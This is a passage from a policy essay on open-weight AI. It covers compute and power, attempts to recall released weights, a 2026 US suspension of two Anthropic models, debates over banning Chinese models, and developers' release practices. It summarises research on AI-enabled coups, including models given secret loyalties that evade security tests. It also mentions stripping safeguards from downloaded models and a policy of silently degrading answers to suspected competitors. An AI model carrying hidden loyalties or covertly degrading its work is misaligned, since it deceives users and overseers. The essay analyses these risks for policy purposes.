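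Steeply diminishing returns would limit this advantage. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving an AI system's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. If the relationship is smooth, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the error. A small drop in error can still be valuable. If a job has a hundred steps, each with a 1% chance of failure, the job succeeds 37% of the time, and halving the error raises that to 61%. A curve for test error therefore does not directly give a value for $b$.

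### A better private model and faster research

So far, both sides have had the same weights. If the richer side keeps a model twice as good, its advantage doubles at every value of $b$. But to make up for its worse model, the poorer side needs $2^{1/b}$ times as much compute as before, which is twice as much when $b=1$, four times when $b=0.5$ and sixteen times when $b=0.25$.

Open release therefore does most to equalise power where extra copies add little. In the table's last row, publishing the private model would cut the richer side's advantage from 3.6 to 1.8 when $b=0.25$, which is not far from parity, and from 20 to 10 when $b=1$. On some tasks the weaker model may fail, in which case $q$ is zero and ten thousand copies produce no more than one copy would.

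AI that speeds up AI research can make a lead grow. Suppose both sides start with the same model, and the poorer side's research improves its version by 10% a year. The richer side has ten times the compute and keeps its improvements secret. If yearly improvement is proportional to research output, the richer side's version improves by about 32% a year when $b=0.5$ and 100% when $b=1$. After three years, its overall advantage has grown from 3.2 times to 5.4 times in the first case and from 10 times to 60 times in the second. Publishing its latest model would return the advantage to its starting size, but the lead would grow again as the richer side made new secret improvements.

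This calculation leaves out forces that could widen the lead and others that could limit it. Better models would speed up the research itself, and a company could sell the models' work to buy more chips. But useful ideas may become harder to find, and the poorer side may learn from the richer one through distillation or published papers. If these limiting forces are strong enough, the lead levels off. The insurance argument holds only if they are that strong or the leader keeps publishing.

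### Exclusive access and coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, described how such a lead could turn into political control in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a state has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove that obstacle, even in an established democracy.

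The Forethought paper describes three routes to a coup. In one, military or government leaders replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. In another, the head of an AI project gives its systems a secret loyalty that security tests fail to detect and that takes effect after the armed forces have deployed them. In the third, a few officials or executives get exclusive early access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gather power until they can stage a coup. Among other remedies, the paper recommends that AI projects share their most capable systems with several independent parties.

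Open release most directly counters exclusive access, because everyone gets the published model at once and can study what it can do. But it ends exclusive access only to that model. A group planning a coup would presumably use a better, unpublished one. Even if that model were published too, the number of copies each side could run would still matter. A parliament that has the same weights as the executive but can run only a hundredth as many copies may struggle to review what the executive's copies are doing.

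Open weights offer less protection against hidden loyalties and against an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Outsiders can examine a published model for hidden loyalties, but the weights may not reveal them, and the army may be using an altered version that nobody outside has seen. An AI workforce loyal to one leader is dangerous because of its size and the weapons or offices it controls. Having copies of the underlying model doesn't give citizens a workforce of that size or control of those weapons or offices.

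Open release could even help such a leader. A government with plenty of chips could download a strong model, strip out its safeguards and train it to obey, without needing an AI company's cooperation. Sutskever's worry about someone with overwhelming hardware applies here too. An open developer gives up a closed developer's power to refuse an unlawful order or cut off its customers. How much this matters depends on whether closed developers would refuse, and on whether the government could steal the weights or force them to comply.

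### What a copy provides without scale

Even a single copy on a modest machine protects its holder against confiscation and censorship, and it preserves the knowledge in the weights if the developer fails. It also lets people ask questions without an operator recording them. These benefits don't depend on how many copies anyone else runs. James Landay told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that users of a closed model don't own their history with it and have no leverage to leave. Keeping the model and its records at home gives a user both that ownership and that leverage.

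A copy of a model does not come with the compute to use it at scale, and people on both sides of the dispute concede this. Dario Amodei wrote in the statement that Anthropic published in July that harmless open models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". Fortune (2026) later reported his view that AI naturally concentrates economic power because training and serving strong models takes so much compute, and that open models solve only part of this problem. He did not think this meant that only one or a few companies would survive. Konwinski, who argues for openness, writes that frontier-scale compute is increasingly scarce and that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get any.

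Weights are non-rival, meaning that one person's copy leaves no less for anyone else, while an hour of chip time used by one person is unavailable to others. Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places frontier compute at the highly rival end of the resources that AI needs. Publishing weights does not create more chips. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia's interest in open models includes having many customers who are each too weak to develop their own chips.

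### Open weights without public compute

Governments could provide the missing compute. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that publishing weights and building public computing centres can each fail without the other. If the weights are open but the public has no compute, the power to audit a model returns to whoever owns the chips. A public centre that rents out time on closed models makes its operator the new gatekeeper.

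Lovén goes further and claims that adopting only some of the measures can be worse than adopting none, because powerful actors adapt to the measures that exist and exploit the absence of the others. The claim is plausible in politics. A legislature might point to free models as proof that AI is already open to everyone, then refuse to pay for public chips. But Lovén argues for the claim without data or a worked model, and the simple model above does not produce that result by itself. If everyone gets weights twice as good, everyone's output doubles and the ratio between rich and poor stays the same. The poorer side is better off in absolute terms, which matters if it only needs to reach a certain level.

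The two measures could work if the rules tie them together, for example by requiring a public computing cooperative to offer open weights, or by attaching access to shared chips to an open licence. Lovén does not say that they must fail. The BigScience collaboration, which Garrido-Merchán cites, trained openly licensed language models on supercomputer time granted by public bodies. Shared compute still needs rules about who gets it. Garrido-Merchán applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage fisheries and irrigation. She found that lasting arrangements match what people may take to what they must contribute. A public computing centre would have to decide whether a hospital, a university or a group of dissidents comes first, and a government that controls the decision could turn the dissidents away.

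### Parity or sufficiency

Defenders of open release can reply that people resisting domination don't need to match the dominant side. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes a commercial version of this argument, recommending that frontier-scale capability be reserved for "genuine frontier problems" and that efficient, specialised models be used for everything else. Alexander (2026) makes a political version. He thinks open weights could determine whether people enter an AI-dominated future as free yeomen or as corporate serfs. Yeomen were small farmers who were never as rich as lords, but because they owned their land, they could support themselves without a lord's permission.

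In the model, sufficiency means producing some required amount $T$. The compute needed is

$$C_{\min}=k\left(\frac{T}{q}\right)^{1/b}$$

If $T$ is no greater than $q$, one copy can do the job and a single machine is enough. A clinic summarising its records may be in this position whatever anyone else owns. A job that takes ten times one copy's output needs 10 copies when $b=1$ and 100 when $b=0.5$. So a low $b$ narrows the gap between rich and poor, but it also makes large jobs harder for the poor because those jobs need more copies. With a model twice as good, the job would need only 5 or 25 copies, respectively. For someone with few chips, continued releases of better or cheaper-to-run open models can therefore be worth more than a modest increase in hardware.

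In cyber defence, a defender can have enough compute to protect a program even when the attacker has much more. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and each round of searching has a 63% chance of finding any given flaw. After one round, the defender has fixed about 63, leaving about 37. An attacker who searches ten times as hard will find nearly all of those. If the defender instead does five rounds and the attacker fifty, the attacker still has a tenfold advantage, but on average fewer than one flaw remains to exploit. Defenders can also share repairs, so a volunteer who fixes a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update.

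The example assumes that both sides can find the same flaws. A better private model may find kinds of flaws that the open one misses however long it searches, and an attacker may need only one. New code also brings new flaws, so the defender needs steady access to compute to keep searching.

In other contests, the required amount rises with the opponent's output. An opposition party answering government propaganda may not need to match its volume, but probably needs to produce some fraction of it. If that fraction is a tenth and both sides have the same model, the party needs 10% of the government's compute when $b=1$ and only 1% when $b=0.5$. If the government has a private model twice as good, those shares rise to 20% and 4%. None of these cases requires equal compute, but most require far more than a few home computers can provide.

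In 2015, Altman expected the good majority of AIs to contain the bad minority, as happens among people. But the number of AI copies someone can run depends on the chips they own, so a minority of people with most of the compute can run most of the copies. The majority of people would have to pool their compute and agree on how to use it, and they might fail to do so even if they had enough in total.

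Bostrom had further doubts about relying on many AIs to keep one another in check. Copies or close relatives of the same model may share the same flaw, and openness could make this more likely by encouraging developers to build on the same code. He also questioned how long a balance between competing AIs would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law. In favour of wide distribution, he suggested that having some share of a future civilisation's resources may matter far more to an individual than having a large one. But people would need a way to keep that share. Bostrom compared them to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to stay safe by siding with a strong coalition. A country that has open weights but rents its chips from a more powerful ally would be in a similar position, since the ally could stop renting them out.

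## Cases in which released weights or closed access were withdrawn

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights keeps them even if an ally stops renting out chips. Several companies have tried to take back released weights since 2023. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "cannot be recalled" once released. The record so far supports this, although nobody has tried very hard. Closed access has been much easier to end. In June 2026, the US government ended it for every customer of two models with one letter, in less than five hours.

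### Attempts to take weights back

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, which removed a programmer's script for downloading the weights.

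People kept using the model. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that runs LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, and academic groups fine-tuned chatbots from it. Meta's legal claim still affected how these groups shared their work. The team behind Vicuna, one of the chatbots, at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to find the original weights themselves. Unofficial copies of the first LLaMA stayed on Hugging Face for years. Meta had little reason to pursue them after July 2023, when it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

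Unlike LLaMA, which leaked, WizardLM-2 was released deliberately. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published two WizardLM-2 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, then withdrew them about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to test them for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and put them back on Hugging Face. Commercial hosts sold access to the larger model for many months afterwards, which the licence allowed. Microsoft could not undo the release, but it could still withhold later models, and a third model that the team had promised within days never officially appeared.

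Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, remained available after two companies tried to withdraw it. Runway, which had helped develop the model, published the weights in October 2022. Stability AI, which had supplied much of the computing power, asked Hugging Face to take them down, then dropped the request. In August 2024, Runway deleted its Hugging Face page without giving a reason. Many programs downloaded the model automatically from that page, so they stopped working until they were pointed to another copy. A mirror soon appeared on Hugging Face under nearly the same name, and ordinary users could switch to another copy by changing one line of text.

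In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the public collection of image links from which developers had drawn the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It recommended that people stop distributing versions of the model without added safeguards wherever feasible, but copies remained easy to find.

In September 2025, shortly after releasing VibeVoice under the MIT License, Microsoft disabled its code repository because people were using the tool in ways the company had not intended. VibeVoice generates speech and can imitate a person's voice. Microsoft also took down the weights of the larger version, but volunteers republished the code and the weights. That November, Google removed its open model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a criminal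 accusation against her. Google left the weights available for download.

In all of these cases a company attempted the recall, and none pressed very hard. Microsoft had given up its right to object by choosing permissive licences. Meta had kept a legal claim but only sent notices to websites, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. No court ordered a cloud company to delete its copies, and no police force searched for disks. The record also consists mostly of popular models, because a model that fifty people downloaded could disappear without anyone writing about it.

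The cases are therefore good evidence that copies of a popular model survive after its publisher withdraws it, but weak evidence about whether they would survive a determined government's attempt to remove them. The larger size of newer models probably makes little difference. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

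### Eighteen days without Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government letter on 12 June 2026 ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations. Fable 5, which has the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards, had been on general release for three days.

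Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the letter required a licence to export the models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody.

Simon Willison, a software developer, was running a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, recorded a reply at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and an error at 9:59. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model that the order did not cover. The cut-off came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

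The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Provos (2026), in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*, cites press reports that the warning came from Amazon, which is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. It added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to repair the problem. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, notes that the public record doesn't settle who was right. Customers had no part in the dispute but lost access to the model.

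Access came back in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 30 June, eighteen days after the letter, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* describes the restrictions as mostly dropped.

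In return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses, and to assign research teams to keep its models from conflicting with government priorities. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Customers got the same models back, but from a supplier that now had closer ties to the government that had cut off their access. Bove adds that the government might still turn the models off whenever it sees fit, which was a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

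The shutdown may have been short because it was expensive. Willison (2026), on 26 June, quoted Dean Ball, who was working for OpenAI by July, as arguing that a laboratory earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is four months, an eighteen-day shutdown takes up 15% of it. Ball also pointed out that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. A government that wants those data centres has a reason to restore access quickly, but that reason is weaker if it cares more about political control than investment.

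### A supplier that could refuse

The June order followed an earlier conflict in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a company's products out of its contracts. A judge later struck down the government's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

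The shutdown supports the insurance argument for open weights more strongly than the designation does, though supporters often mention the two together. The shutdown removed a service from customers who had done nothing wrong, and a downloaded model would have kept running. The designation worked through customers' contracts, so having a copy of the blacklisted model would have given a defence contractor very little protection. The contractor would still have risked losing its contract by using the model.

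The dispute behind the designation is also a problem for the argument for open release, because Anthropic was using a power to refuse that developers give up when they publish their weights. People who fear their government will cut off their access and people who fear it will watch them may therefore want different things from a developer.

### What Provos and others concluded from the shutdown

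Niels Provos, a security engineer, published his essay two days after the models were shut down. He had already argued that a closed model does not belong inside a company's trusted systems, because its price, values, refusals and availability can all change while the customer's own code stays the same. The shutdown was his best example of a change in availability, and he wrote that "resilience requires a model no one else can recall."

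Provos bases his argument on what programmers call pinning. A company can keep the exact version of a database or compiler that it tested and run it for as long as it likes, but it cannot do this with a closed model because it has no copy. Provos would use ordinary deterministic software wherever it suffices, and closed frontier models for offline work such as testing, where an interruption does little damage. He would use open weights for anything that serves live users. He objects less to programming with closed models, since the customer keeps the resulting code after access ends.

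Provos also warns against partial withdrawal that customers cannot see. His example is Anthropic's short-lived policy of silently degrading Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be building competing models. Anthropic expected the policy to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, and Provos could not show that it had ever affected his work. But suspicion alone led him to keep Fable 5 away from any code where hidden sabotage would have mattered.

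Much of the best open work is Chinese, and Provos notes that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, presented the coming open release of its GLM-5.2 model as an answer to American export controls. He writes that buying access from Z.ai's own servers would only swap one foreign supplier for another. To gain independence, the customer has to download the weights and run them. Provos has a stake in this advice because he develops an open-source program for running AI agents on one's own machine, but the technical point is sound.

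Others made parts of this argument. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said after the shutdown that it is never a good idea to have only one option. In *Fable & Mythos, Export Control, and the Case for Openness*, the French consultancy inno3 called openness a source of resilience when regulation is unpredictable, and suggested that developers might open their models to keep selling abroad. More than 80 security specialists led by Alex Stamos protested that the order took tools from defenders while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere.

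Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, drew a different lesson. He observed that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place", and that two Chinese laboratories had published strong open models around the time of the ban. But he asked for a lawful procedure for switching models off, with a stated threshold, written reasons and a way to contest the decision. In his own example, the Firefox team had used an early version of Mythos to find and fix 271 bugs in a single release. A copy of an open model might not have been enough for a team like that, because it wants the model that finds the most bugs, and Krikorian did not say that the open models matched it.

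Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both stayed online in June, so a customer could have protected itself without an open model by buying from two closed suppliers. Open weights add the most protection when one order can cut off several suppliers at once. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being cut off in a given year. If the cut-offs are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If the same order always covers both, the chance is 5%, and the second contract adds no protection. The June directive named two models from one company, but inno3 argues that its legal basis could extend to any closed model without a new law.

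### The debate over banning Chinese models

Provos wrote that a downloaded model runs "where no external order can reach it". By July, officials in Washington were discussing what orders could do about open weights. The people such orders could reach were mostly those using the weights.

Pressure on Chinese developers had been building before that. In June a US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which companies may not export controlled goods without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of large-scale covert distillation of American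 models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies, but he considered an outright ban a mistake. His main example was the break-in at Hugging Face, which an American company had caused by accident. After closed models refused to help, Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker and did in hours what would usually have taken days. A ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face without this tool.

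Most of the published arguments opposed a ban. The Atlantic Council warned that a ban could weaken competition in the United States, where startups and researchers regularly use open models, and preferred regulating conduct to regulating code. Brookings compared a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, and expected other countries to retaliate. In a July statement reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Dario Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American laboratories from competition but argued that it would do little about the real danger, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

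By mid-October the administration had neither imposed a general ban on Chinese open models nor listed any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). There was instead a series of narrower rules about what the government itself may buy and use.

In late July the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, using a 2018 law on supply-chain security in government purchasing. It did not make the order public until 19 October. The department's concerns included DeepSeek's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could read American data. These concerns apply much more to the company's app and online service than to its weights, because an agency can run the weights on its own computers without sending anything to China. The order still covers software that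 other companies have built with DeepSeek's technology, although agencies may apply for exceptions.

The scope of the US order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems is unclear. A BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) raises the question of whether "developed using" DeepSeek means software that calls the model while it runs, or any program whose author once had the model's help in writing it. Some services also choose a model automatically for each request, so an agency might be using DeepSeek without knowing. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order changed little outside government. Udinmwen notes that it does not cover private computers or personal use (*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate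 DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026).

When Zhou wrote, Congress was still considering two further restrictions. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar the whole federal government from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would keep models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, out of the Defense Department. It also covers "derivative models", including those made from the developers' models by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. A contractor therefore could not avoid the rule by slightly retraining and renaming a Chinese model, provided that an inspector could prove where the model came from.

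### What a ban could reach

The order that shut down Fable 5 would be hard to apply to a published model. It relied on rules under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export, even inside the United States. Inno3 points out that a model anyone can download without prior access control is in principle outside those rules. A January 2025 regulation on AI exports, which the government withdrew that May, likewise covered only closed weights. This legal protection is weaker than the physical one because the Commerce Department wrote the exemption for published material and could narrow it, as it has for encryption software, which must meet extra conditions to qualify.

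The Entity List restricts what others may send to a listed company but does not stop them from using what the company has published, so it would not work as a ban. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, when it was called Zhipu, and Hugging Face could still run GLM-5.2 eighteen months later. Being listed does make it harder for a developer to train its next model.

To enforce a ban on distribution, the government would have to act through companies it can find. Tech Policy Press argues that this would work better than critics suppose, because most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can bind. The article compares dangerous models to guns and child sexual abuse material, where laws don't stop every offender but do make the banned items harder to get, and few people think the laws should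 be repealed because some offenders evade them. Khawam similarly holds that export controls can still work after publication if they act at the right chokepoints.

These arguments are persuasive about the number of users, but less so about the most capable ones, such as a foreign intelligence service that downloaded the file on the first day. Whether a ban succeeds therefore depends on its purpose. A letter to a few cloud companies would do much to keep a model out of American offices but almost nothing to keep it from a hostile state.

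Businesses would probably comply without much enforcement. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need controls on every internal tool and autonomous agent that sends requests to a restricted model, in case a foreign employee used the model indirectly. A company that receives such advice is unlikely to keep an illegal model in daily use. Even the narrow purchasing rules may have a wider effect. Zhou expects some firms that serve federal agencies or regulated industries to rely less on Chinese models, which saves them from running two sets of software.

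The US ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, suggests what a rule against a foreign model might look like. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the company from selling its products in the United States, and later that year from supplying updates to existing customers. People who already had the software could legally keep using it. A ban on new versions of an AI model would hurt users more slowly, because the model would keep all its abilities and only fall behind newer ones, while antivirus software is nearly worthless soon after updates stop.

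Governments have the most power over new versions, since restrictions on chips or exports would not delete existing copies. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips over the internet, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Beijing could also slow new releases. Uren describes reports that China was considering its own export limits on new open models, and he doubts that its government will stay comfortable with publishing ever stronger models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

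A ban can thus leave many more copies of a model in existence than people may lawfully use. Some promises of open release depend only on copies existing, while others depend on lawful use. A dissident with a model on a home computer can keep it, but only by breaking the law. A hospital that follows the law has to stop using a banned model even though it still has a copy. Protection from monopoly suffers most, because it needs companies that openly sell access to the same model, and a ban would close those companies first.

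Constitutional law might limit such a ban in the United States. Federal appeals courts have treated source code as speech in disputes over the export of encryption software. Weights are harder to classify as speech, since no person writes them and hardly anyone can read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether they count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include free-speech protections either way. A second obstacle is that the law presidents use for most economic sanctions exempts "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok.

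A legislature could go further and punish possession. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison terms of up to twenty years, and critics read the bill as covering anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights. It did not pass. That year the British government proposed a much narrower measure, with far more public support, to make it a crime to possess an AI model adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. A general ban on possession would be difficult to enforce for a model that fits on a laptop. It would be easier to enforce for Kimi K3, because almost everyone who can gather the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends owns a data centre or rents space in one.

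## The record of who keeps releasing models and who pays

Even if no government bans open models, the supply of new ones depends on developers, who can change their minds about releasing them. Several of the main developers have done so since 2023, some more than once.

### How quickly old weights lose value

A published model's abilities stay fixed while closed models improve. Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) allow a rough estimate of how fast a published model falls behind. They come from tests by METR, an independent evaluator, which measure the longest task a model can complete in half its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles about every 5.5 months for the best closed models, and that open models reach the same length about 4.4 months later.

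Suppose open releases stopped today and the closed trend continued. After $t$ months, the last open model could handle tasks this fraction as long as the closed frontier could:

$$h(t)=2^{-(t+4.4)/5.5}$$

At the start, the open model can do tasks 57% as long as closed models can. That falls to 13% after a year and 3% after two. If closed models can now do a 12-hour task, the open model can do one of about 7 hours. In a year, it could still do a 7-hour task, while closed models could do one of about 54 hours.

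The value of handling longer tasks depends on the user. A clinic that uses a model for twenty-minute jobs loses nothing by lagging the frontier, while a software company whose rivals give their models a week's work at a time may lose its customers. The interval between releases also matters. Under the formula, holders fall to 27% of the frontier just before each release if a new open model comes out every six months, and to 13% if one comes out every year. A developer that lost part of its computing power could slip from a six-month schedule to a yearly one.

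### What the developers did

| Developer | Published weights | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3.1 (July 2024), Llama 4 (April 2025), Muse Glimmer (August 2026), Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Spark (April 2026), Muse Wonder (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) and its other leading models |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (April 2025) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) |
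| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025), V4 (2026) | None of these main models |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-5.2 (mid-2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GLM-4 (January 2024) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025), Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Kimi k1.5 (January 2025) |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B (September 2023), Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Mistral Large (February 2024), Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) |
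| Ai2 | OLMo (February 2024), OLMo 3 (November 2025) | None of its main models |
| Swiss public consortium | Apertus (September 2025) | None |

*Selected releases, not a complete list.*

Meta has changed course twice. It published its Llama models for more than two years, but in July 2025, after a poor reception for Llama 4, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The first Muse Spark, in April 2026, was closed. By August, *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) was describing the small Muse Glimmer as part of a renewed open-source strategy. On 15 October, Meta released a larger model, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two linked Apple desktop computers, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

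*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) rightly puts the conditions in its headline. As *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) explains, a company that deploys the model and takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence from Meta. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and the terms also cover the model's outputs and models made from it. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious cases. But the largest cloud companies are far above the revenue threshold, so Meta keeps some control over the most important hosts.

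Meta also gave away a model it had already surpassed. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had already released version 1.3, and a few days before the open release it had introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly released gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019, two days before launching the closed GPT-5.

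Alibaba publishes many models but has withheld some of its largest, and Alderson observed in mid-2026 that more of them were appearing first, or only, through its paid service. Alderson also saw other developers tightening their licences. Moonshot, for example, requires very large users of Kimi K2.6 to display the model's name. DeepSeek, however, made its terms more permissive.

Moonshot AI took the largest single step. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 16 July 2026, and its Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), counted down to the release of the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) confirms that the weights came out that day. Moonshot also published a technical report and three pieces of the software it had used for training. Other developers can use that software to train their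 own models, which makes the release more useful for renewal than weights alone.

A promise to release a model is a weaker commitment than a release. Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 with test scores, but Lambert noted on 17 October that the weights were not yet out. The same was true of Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection AI. Moonshot kept its promise to release, but that promise covered only eleven days.

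### Beijing's draft rules

Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than twenty Chinese open models would rank above the best Western one. The Chinese government could therefore interrupt much of the supply. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters relied on three unnamed people, two of whom said the limits might apply only to future models. Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in May. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open tools, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or within China.

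Days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping called in one speech for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. He has no doubt that Beijing could stop releases, and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He thinks a growing danger of cyberattacks on China could change their minds. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, since anyone trying to mobilise people would still have to use platforms that the state monitors closely. If he is right, Beijing tolerates open models partly because it expects them to be of little help to its opponents. This counts against the hope that open weights protect people from political lock-in, at least in China.

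On 16 October the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. It left out technology that developers had already made public, in effect admitting that a release is permanent. It took comments on the draft until 15 November but required companies to register exports of the listed technologies immediately.

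The draft sets high thresholds for large models: more than $10^{26}$ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. These figures come from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold but was already public. The draft would also ban exports of any large model trained on what the state classifies as "core data". It would not cover selling access to a model through an online service.

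So far the licensing requirement is mostly a formality. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that companies wanting to open-source AI technology would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied. The state-affiliated account reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had already registered and gained the right to release models openly. But developers who once could just upload a file must now tell the government first, and the ministry could later start refusing some applications.

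### Why companies give weights away

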